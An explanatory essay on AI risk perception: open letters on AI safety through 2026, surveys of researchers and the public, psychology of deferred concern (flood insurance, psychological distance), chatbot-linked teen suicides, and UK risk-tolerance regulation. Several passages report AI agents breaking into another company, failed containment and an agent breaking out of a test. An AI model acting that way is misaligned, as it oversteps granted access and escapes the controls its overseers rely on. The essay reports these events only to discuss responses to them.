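In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Elon Musk was among the signers. The letter, as copied on the Longterm Wiki, says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The signers therefore objected to the speed of development and also to who was deciding, and the second objection is the one critics made about Asilomar. Developers did not pause, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that systems are now substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4.

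Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They risked little by signing, because the statement named a priority but no particular action. Their signatures still mattered as an acknowledgement, because it is hard to blame a fear on public ignorance when the people building the technology have signed a statement of it.

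The request in October 2025 was much stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports over 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates.

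Requiring public buy-in would give people outside the field something close to a veto. In support, the institute could cite its own poll, quoted in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), in which only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. But the statement is too short to explain how anyone would measure buy-in or consensus, and no government has adopted the ban.

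Employees of AI companies issued the next major appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

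The employees feared that AI would soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes their request that the US government "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to control the pace. They did not ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause", and that the companies wanted the option of one. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so an option that binds all of them could be valuable, and it is easier to sign than a promise to stop.

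In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the letter's list of signers on the first day, and 267 of the 1,134 people on it were anonymous. If nearly a quarter of signers preferred to hide their names even though their own bosses were signing, some employees may not say everything they think in public.

The response was mostly voluntary. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety urged AI companies to coordinate the pace of their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The same month, six companies signed an agreement with the White House, but it had no means of enforcement.

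University scientists thought this was too little. On 13 October they published a letter that, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026), accused the companies of irresponsible negligence. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and sets out three requests:

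- Companies should by default cut models capable of cyberattacks off from outside networks, a measure called air gapping.
- Governments and experts should create an international body to set standards for giving such models more access.
- Companies should report every security incident in which containment fails to that body, which would eventually make the reports public.

This is the closest any of the letters comes to the containment rules of 1975. But the biologists restricted their own experiments, whereas the signers of this letter work at universities and research centres and want companies to restrict theirs. The signers therefore sacrifice less and have less control over the result.

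*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads on technology at the European Commission, said the EU's AI Act already gave enough protection. Yann LeCun did not sign, and described the break-ins as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. Someone could agree with him and still support air gapping, since engineering failures of this kind also need fixing.

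Other groups have written appeals without an invitation from AI researchers. In March 2026, unions, religious organisations and parents' groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI. CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes a July statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments and businesses to prepare at once for economic upheaval.

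### Effort devoted to safety

Signing a statement takes only a minute, so the share of research time and money that goes to safety would be better evidence of how scientists behave. But any figure depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can make its safety effort look large by including that work. A count of published papers would miss any research that companies keep private.

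Researchers' own opinions are a rough guide to whether their field is doing enough. Most respondents to AI Impacts' survey want more safety research, so they evidently think the field is doing too little. Funders and employers limit what they can study, but many of them have some choice, so researchers as a group have not fully acted on their own judgement.

### How each group of scientists does

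University researchers now do well at acknowledging the fear and speaking about it in public, and they disagree openly. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate.

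University researchers do worse on sharing decisions about AI with the public. Among UCL's respondents, who mostly worked at universities or research organisations, only about four people (0.1%) named the public's lack of involvement in governing AI as their greatest worry. About fifty times as many (5.4%) named public misunderstanding. Respondents could name only one main worry, so those who didn't name lack of involvement may well still favour involving the public.

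Company researchers have the best opportunity to investigate because they have access to unreleased models. Several companies also disclosed break-ins by their own systems, which counts in their favour, but their other conduct is less convincing. Infobae cites a report by elDiario.es that OpenAI employees had warned managers about dangerous behaviour by its agents before the break-in, and that the company continued the experiments to avoid delaying its commercial plans. If that is right, the researchers took the danger seriously but their employer did not. Companies did pause some work during the summer, but according to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November. The signers of the July letter asked only governments for help, not the public, which fits UCL's finding that company researchers more often think the public worries too much.

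Safety specialists clearly acknowledge the fear and investigate it, since that is their job. Some of them work inside the companies that are racing to build the technology. They may be reducing the danger, or they may be making a dangerous project look more responsible than it is, and outsiders can hardly tell which. Field's conclusion that the first step is to teach unconcerned experts the ideas of AI safety also follows the deficit model.

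Researchers on technology and society have done the most to involve the public. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues built a website to collect the views of 330 US adults and compared them with those of 100 influential people in AI chosen by Time magazine. The public worried about losing control to AI and saw few benefits, while the influential people talked about regulation and saw many benefits. Academics on Time's list were closer to the public in their views than most, and billionaires were further away. The comparison is loose because the influential people's views came from magazine interviews in 2023. The team also suggests that the influential people talk about regulation to distract attention from profit, but this is a guess about their motives.

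But this group can be selective about which fears it listens to. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work with researchers on harms that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The public in Moreira's study feared loss of control, which many of these researchers call speculative. Researchers may have good reasons to think those people are mistaken, but they still owe them an investigation and an answer, like those the physicists gave about the atmosphere.

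## Why concern waits until a danger becomes personal

People who worry about AI but do nothing about it may have good reasons. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, fears for his job but sees no way to control what happens to it. Others may be waiting for better evidence, which is sensible if the evidence is coming and waiting does little harm. Deferral is the narrower case of people who already accept that a danger is real but put off a useful step against it until the danger hurts them or someone close to them.

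Suppose a family owns a house by a river and has seen on the official flood map that their street is at risk. They can afford insurance and keep meaning to buy it. If they buy it the week after their street floods, they had been putting it off, because they learned almost nothing new from the flood. But if the flood also reached streets that the map marked as safe, they were responding to new evidence. The difference matters for AI because another report or a better forecast may persuade someone who is waiting for evidence, but will do little for someone who is putting off action.

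Psychologists have suggested several reasons why people defer concern about a danger. It may feel remote, or people may have learned to ignore it after years without a disaster. They may also expect it to strike somebody else, or have more pressing worries. Remoteness is probably the most popular explanation, but experiments have given it little support.

### Learning from uneventful days

People can learn about a risk by reading the odds or by living with the danger. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that these two ways of learning can lead to opposite choices. They gave 100 students in Israel simple gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid before choosing one to play for money.

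In one gamble, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lose nothing. The risky option loses slightly more on average (0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, which is like buying insurance. Of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons, only 28% took it. Each percentage comes from 25 students, and 32 points were worth 64 cents, so the exact figures don't mean much. But in all six gambles in the experiment, the two groups differed in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, and in five of them the difference was statistically significant.

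Probability explains much of the effect. Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of missing a 1-in-10 event in seven presses is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A student who never saw the large loss had no reason to fear it. Similarly, a "100-year" flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so a family that lives by a river for 30 years has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never seeing one. For most such families, decades of experience will suggest that the river is safe.

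Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events when they judge from experience. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the effect to sampling error, meaning that people reason sensibly from what they have seen but have not seen enough. Hertwig and colleagues also considered a second cause, that people give too much weight to whatever they saw most recently. Telling people the odds should help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, people may know the odds and still act on recent experience.

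Experts can make the same mistake. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. A parent who reads that figure may be alarmed. A doctor who knows the same figure has vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure, so the two may disagree about the vaccine.

This could help explain why people tell pollsters they fear AI and then carry on as before. A poll question describes a disaster, and people tend to give too much weight to rare events when they read descriptions of them. The rest of the time, they use chatbots that help with their emails and do them no visible harm. The students in Hertwig's study were choosing between buttons, not thinking about AI, so this is only a plausible guess.

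### What a flood changes

Flood insurance is a good test of whether experience changes behaviour outside the laboratory. In the United States, homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, and anyone can look up the local flood map. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for people whose homes have flooded, so a jump in sales after a flood is unlikely to reflect a change in price.

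Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared 18 years of insurance records with 643 major floods. After a flood, policies per head in the flooded communities rose by up to 9%, then fell steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) also found that recent floods raised purchases in the state of Georgia between 1978 and 2010, but that the effect quickly faded.

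A 9% rise is also quite small. In a town with 100 policies before the flood, about nine more households would have one at the peak. Experience changes behaviour, but most uninsured people evidently still don't buy insurance after a flood.

Gallagher notes that one more flood adds very little to decades of records, so people who weighed all the available information would hardly react to it. In a shorter account, Gallagher (2014) concludes that homeowners seem less able to use information from many years ago, even when detailed maps summarise it. This comes close to deferral as defined above, since the maps already showed the danger.

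The later fall in insurance sales is harder to interpret. Some residents may forget the flood, but others move away, and the people who replace them may count only the floods they have lived through. Sales returned to normal faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers explain part of the decline. Gallagher had only community totals, so he could not separate forgetting from turnover. Going without insurance can also be reasonable, because most homeowners pay premiums 30–40% higher than the damage the government expects.

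Seeing a flood on the local news was enough to make some people buy insurance, even when their own community stayed dry. Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but received the same local television stations as one that had. Insurance sales there rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television area, the effect did not depend on how far people lived from the water or whether the flooded place had a similar history of floods to their own, although a flood in a similar place should be more informative.

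Weber (2006) argues in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that worry drives people to manage risks, and that people who are not alarmed do not take precautions. Pictures of a neighbouring town under water both inform and alarm people, while a flood map only informs them.

But people may have a limited capacity for worry. Weber warns that raising concern about global warming could reduce concern about other risks. If so, flood insurance sales may fade partly because people have started worrying about something else, though insurance records can't show this. Similarly, someone who fears AI may worry about it less when they also have rent to pay and a sick parent. Weber adds that worry may be necessary but not sufficient for people to protect themselves, which fits the many people who are worried about AI and have done nothing.

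### Whether distance explains inaction

Psychological distance is how remote a danger feels. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) describe its four dimensions: when something happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. According to a well-known theory, people think about remote things in general terms and near things in specific ones. For example, someone might resolve to "exercise regularly" in the distant future, but plan a specific run before work for tomorrow. People who think of a danger only in general terms may struggle to see what to do about it.

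Most people see extinction caused by AI as far off, and many doubt that it will happen at all. But it would kill them along with everyone else, so it isn't a danger only to other people. If distance stops people from acting, it must be distance in time or likelihood, the two kinds that can also be good reasons to wait.

Most of the research on distance is about climate change. Wang and colleagues showed students in Perth, Western Australia, a video of falling rainfall in their region, with the dates altered so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. They then gave each student $10 in coins and let them donate some of it to a local conservation charity. The students donated about $6 on average, and the date of the drought made no significant difference.

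That result is weaker than it sounds, because the altered dates also failed to change how distant climate change felt to the students. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about whether feeling closer to climate change makes people give more. Students who felt closer to it did give somewhat more, whichever video they saw, but closeness may not have caused their generosity. Wang and colleagues note that people who are unwilling to make sacrifices may come to see the problem as more distant, which would produce the same correlation.

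A much larger experiment did change people's views. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but by only 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. None of the 11 methods increased the effort people put into a task that got trees planted, and several reduced it.

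*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites the same experiment as support for reducing distance. It points out that the letter also works by making future people feel closer, so methods that reduce distance ranked first for both belief and policy support. This reading is reasonable if the aim is to win votes for a policy, but it doesn't show that people who feel closer to a danger will do more about it themselves.

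UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), by the psychologist Ben Newell, describes a review by researchers at the University of Groningen, who analysed 27 opinion polls from around the world and found that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans asked thought it had already begun. The researchers also examined 30 studies and found very little evidence that making climate change feel closer leads people to act. In some studies, people who thought it affected those in faraway places were more willing to support action.

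Newell thinks campaigners should instead convince people that they can act and that acting will work, and make it cheaper and easier to do so. Other people's behaviour may matter too. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues in which neither a message that made the future feel near nor an appeal to social norms had any effect alone. When the two were combined, people intended to do more and later said they had done more. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, likewise finds little evidence in earlier research that reducing psychological distance works on its own.

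If AI is similar, persuading people that the danger is near will not achieve much unless they also have something useful to do. Someone who fears a flood can buy insurance right away, but it is much less clear what someone who fears superintelligent AI should do.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

People can also accept that a danger is near but expect it to hit somebody else. Research on the mass media suggests one reason is that news reports mainly affect how serious people think a problem is for society and have much less effect on how they judge their own risk. The polls on AI and jobs fit this pattern, since far more Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities in general than worry about their own jobs.

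*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites another pair of polls with a similar gap. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 workers, 32% thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. The two polls asked different people different questions, so the size of the gap isn't reliable.

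The gap doesn't prove that anyone is wrong, either. If AI is going to eliminate one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect large job losses while nine workers in ten correctly expect to keep their own jobs. To show that people are too optimistic about themselves, a pollster would have to ask the same workers how likely they are to lose their jobs and how likely others in their occupation are to lose theirs. If most workers thought they were safer than their colleagues, some of them would have to be mistaken.

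Even people who fear for their own jobs may not turn to politics. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

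Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public in support of stricter rules for AI. They regard extinction as a real danger, and hope that laws prompted by harm to jobs and children will also help to prevent a catastrophe. Their result might disappoint people who share their aims, but it supports the strategy they recommend.

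The method has limits whoever uses it. Because people had to choose between messages, the scores show only how the messages compared with each other. Everyone might have found the messages about extinction fairly persuasive and still ranked them last. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change its score considerably. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, lowered the score for mental health. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better-written message about extinction might also have raised that theme's score. Nobody in the study had to sign or send anything, so the scores don't show whether a message would lead people to act.

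Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction did so badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war. They argue that nuclear war was not remote from human experience, because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it would mean that people can respond strongly to the threat of mass death if they can picture it.

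The results suggest that concern depends more on a danger being concrete than on its being personal. The strongest responses to messages about jobs and children came from older people, particularly those aged 65 and over with adult children. Many of them must have already retired, so they can hardly have been thinking of their own jobs. People without children ranked the messages about children second. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the team identified a group it calls "World Guardians", who vote and sign petitions more than most. They worry about AI's effect on future generations even though they think their own jobs are fairly safe. The survey shows that some people act on dangers they expect to fall on others, though not that such people are typical, since the team picked out this group partly because its members are politically active.

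The audience at the Harvard University talk did respond to warnings of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the March 2026 event, where Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

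| How much they knew about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their minds most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes people sceptical, and only two of them lowered their estimates. Soares and Kestin ran the study themselves, which is a serious conflict of interest. The participants had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no comparison group, and some participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

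This is consistent with the message test, because an hour of argument can change what people believe about extinction even if a single sentence doesn't make them want to sign a petition. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so few of them lacked concern. The audience gave their opinions again as soon as the event ended, but finding out whether they were putting off action would have required asking them a few months later what they had done.

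### When a harm reaches a family

The deaths of teenagers made harm from chatbots personal for many people. In October 2024 the news media reported the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and in August 2025 that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Both boys had talked at length with chatbots. Setzer's mother sued the company behind the app he used, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI. A lawsuit alone doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

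Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide", "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked when the media covered the boys' deaths, and in April 2023 after a man in Belgium died by suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose sharply as the media covered Raine's death.

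Search data is weak evidence of concern, as the team acknowledges, because it rises and falls with the news and people can search for something without doing anything more. But the timing suggests that one boy's death led more people to look up the regulation of AI than several years of warnings about extinction. Almost none of them can have known him, so they were more like the people who saw a flood on television, though parents in particular could easily imagine the same thing happening to their own child. Many parents were worried before they heard of Raine. In the team's five-country survey in June 2025, 52% of parents were worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship.

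Vivid cases can also mislead. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a few terrible stories may make such deaths seem more common than they are. The stories still show that this kind of harm is possible, and a company can look for dangerous conversations before it knows exactly how common they are.

Legislators responded faster than they usually do to dangers from AI. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who talk about suicide, and to remind users they know are children that they are talking to a machine. The law came a year after the first lawsuit and less than two months after the second.

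It is uncertain how much further such laws will go. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over the suicides will lead to pre-release safety tests, independent audits, and legal liability for companies, all of which could also help with more severe dangers. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits and warnings. California's law is closer to these narrower measures. Its reminders that a chatbot is not human may protect lonely teenagers, but they will not prevent more severe dangers such as an AI agent breaking out of a test.

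### Late alarm among AI's pioneers

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research that made modern AI possible and became publicly alarmed about it late in their careers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The argument that advanced AI could escape human control had been in print for years by then, most prominently in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

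Hinton has said that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were decades away, and that the latest language models changed his mind. If so, he was mainly responding to evidence. A danger that seems 50 years off leaves plenty of time to prepare. A researcher who then sees a machine hold a conversation has evidence, which was not in Bostrom's book, that the danger may be closer than he thought.

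Bengio's account is more mixed. He too has cited ChatGPT as a turning point, but he has also said that he should have paid attention to the danger earlier, and that he began to worry about whether his grandson would have a future. He knew of the argument for years and acted on it when he connected it with his grandson, which looks more like deferral. But the new evidence and his worry about his grandson came at about the same time, and he may not be able to tell how much each mattered.

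Both men also had reasons not to look too closely. It is hard for anyone to accept that their life's work may be dangerous, and neither had experienced an AI disaster that might outweigh decades of harmless research. People also tend to remember their reasons for changing their minds as neater than they were, so the best evidence would be a note from around 2015 of what each man thought a machine would have to do to alarm him. He was waiting for evidence if ChatGPT was the first system to do it, and putting off concern if earlier systems already had.

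## How societies set a tolerable level of risk

People who are alarmed about a danger still have to decide how much of it they can live with. They can't avoid risk entirely. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), pointed out in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that even people who stay at home run some risk, such as a house fire. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a person or society is willing to bear. Researchers and regulators have tried to find it by looking at the risks people already run, asking them what risks they would accept, and comparing what safety measures cost with what they achieve.

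### Risks people already accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed working out a society's risk tolerance from its accident records, a method known as revealed preference. People had had decades to get used to cars, aircraft and electricity, so he thought the number of deaths they put up with from each would show how much they valued its benefits. Starr estimated the deaths and dollar benefits from various activities, then compared voluntary ones, such as skiing and smoking, with ones he classed as involuntary, such as using electric power.

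Chauncey Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the size of the benefit, and no single figure such as 1,000 can describe it.

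Starr also had only four data points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Many people would call flying voluntary, and he had to choose an arbitrary position for natural hazards because they have no benefit. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. They add that Starr attached proper caveats to his results, but people who cited the results often left the caveats out.

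The main objection, which better data would not remove, is that people may put up with a risk without approving of it. They may not know how large it is or may have no alternative. Many thousands of people died early from asbestos they had worked with years before, and the link took a long time to emerge. Under Starr's method, society would count as having accepted those deaths.

### Asking people

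In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high. If other people agree, Starr was wrong to treat existing risks as accepted.

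He may still have been right that people will accept more risk in return for more benefit. Participants in the survey accepted higher levels of risk for more beneficial activities, even though the activities' existing risks had little to do with their benefits.

People who are asked how much risk they would tolerate can demand more safety without giving anything up. Someone who says that power stations should be ten times safer does not have to pay a higher electricity bill. Polls on slowing AI have the same weakness. Seventy-six members of one civic organisation are also too few, and probably too politically active, to represent a country. But a larger sample would not help much if the questions still left out what people would have to give up for more safety.

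### Weighing costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis weighs the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. If a safety measure reduced the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it would prevent one death a year on average, so it would be worth up to £1 million a year, or £10 per person. The £1 million is not the value of any particular person's life, and HSE thought higher figures appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse.

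The strongest objection to cost-benefit analysis is that it adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. It could justify letting a sufficiently profitable factory expose its neighbours to a 1 in 10 chance of death each year. HSE accepts this criticism and says that society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, because the harm is either too likely or too extreme.

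A strong argument for the method is that safety budgets are limited. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society puts too much weight on unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and does too little to reduce the risks of driving and poor diet. If so, moving money from the striking dangers to the everyday ones could save lives. But people may have reasons for treating two dangers differently even when both kill the same number of people.

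### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reports how different groups ranked the same 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th.

When Slovic and his colleagues asked the lay people to estimate deaths in an ordinary year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 activities and technologies. They evidently meant more by "risk" than a count of deaths.

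Slovic found that two groups of qualities explained much of the difference in how people judge risks. He called the first dread, which people feel when they cannot control a danger, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. The second is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a danger is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread better predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate something. Extinction caused by AI would probably score near the top on both.

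Judging a danger by more than its death rate is partly a matter of values. Someone can know the death rate and still object more strongly when the danger falls on people who gain nothing from it. There are also practical reasons to worry more about one accident that kills 1,000 people than about 1,000 accidents that each kill one. HSE notes that a large accident disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible. Caution about new technology can also be reasonable, because a short record with few deaths is weak evidence of safety.

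Dread can also lead people into error. Many of the lay people expected tens of thousands of deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, which is a claim about how reactors fail that engineers can check. One way to separate error from values would be to give people the best available estimate and see whether they still object.

People would often object to a risk even if they knew it was small. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million, which HSE considers very low. People were still angry at landlords who endangered tenants to avoid the cost of a simple safety check, and HSE took action against such landlords. People can think this conduct is wrong without overestimating the number of deaths.

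### The UK scheme

British regulators eventually combined all three methods. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE recalls that many experts thought ordinary people could not grasp such figures. Some said public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone, a view close to the deficit model.

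HSE published its scheme in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It reached its limits in four steps.

1. HSE began with workers. In the most dangerous parts of ordinary industry, such as roofing and work at the coalface, the annual risk of death was around 1 in 1,000. HSE took this as the most that any large group of workers should bear.
2. It then set a limit ten times lower for members of the public, at 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large industrial plant. This was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. A higher risk is unacceptable in any ordinary circumstances.
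3. To find a risk small enough to leave alone, HSE looked at dangers that don't change how people behave. It chose 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, and called anything below this "broadly acceptable".
4. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. They can stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

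HSE calls a risk in this middle range "tolerable", which it distinguishes from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk in return for some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible.

Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. On average, one of them would die this way every five years. A new valve that halved the risk would prevent an average of a tenth of a death a year, which is worth £100,000 at HSE's 2001 value. The company would have to fit the valve if it cost £80,000 a year. It might also have to fit it at £300,000, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just higher. It would not have to spend £50 million. The law does not set an exact limit between these figures, and HSE acknowledges that the courts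 have given little guidance on what "grossly disproportionate" means.

HSE set its two limits much as Starr would have, by looking at risks people already run. Between those limits, the duty to reduce risk depends on weighing costs and benefits, and HSE asked for public comments on the whole scheme. Its limit for the public is ten times lower than its limit for workers, a far smaller gap than Starr's factor of 1,000. HSE gives no calculation for this, saying only that the public's limit should clearly be at least that much lower, so one of the best-known numbers in risk regulation is largely a judgement.

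Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. It estimated that most people living near a modern station would face a risk at or near 1 in a million.

Britain's limits on tolerable risk seldom decide a case, because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often matters more. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. After a public consultation, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities for young people, even though the record showed a low risk of death.

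HSE has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards the risk as intolerable if a single major industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It based this limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements.

The scheme is still in use. In June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British reactors, also applies the framework, but describes its own numerical targets for accidents as reference levels rather than legal limits.

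### Aviation and US nuclear power

In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of nonstop flight to reach a billion hours.

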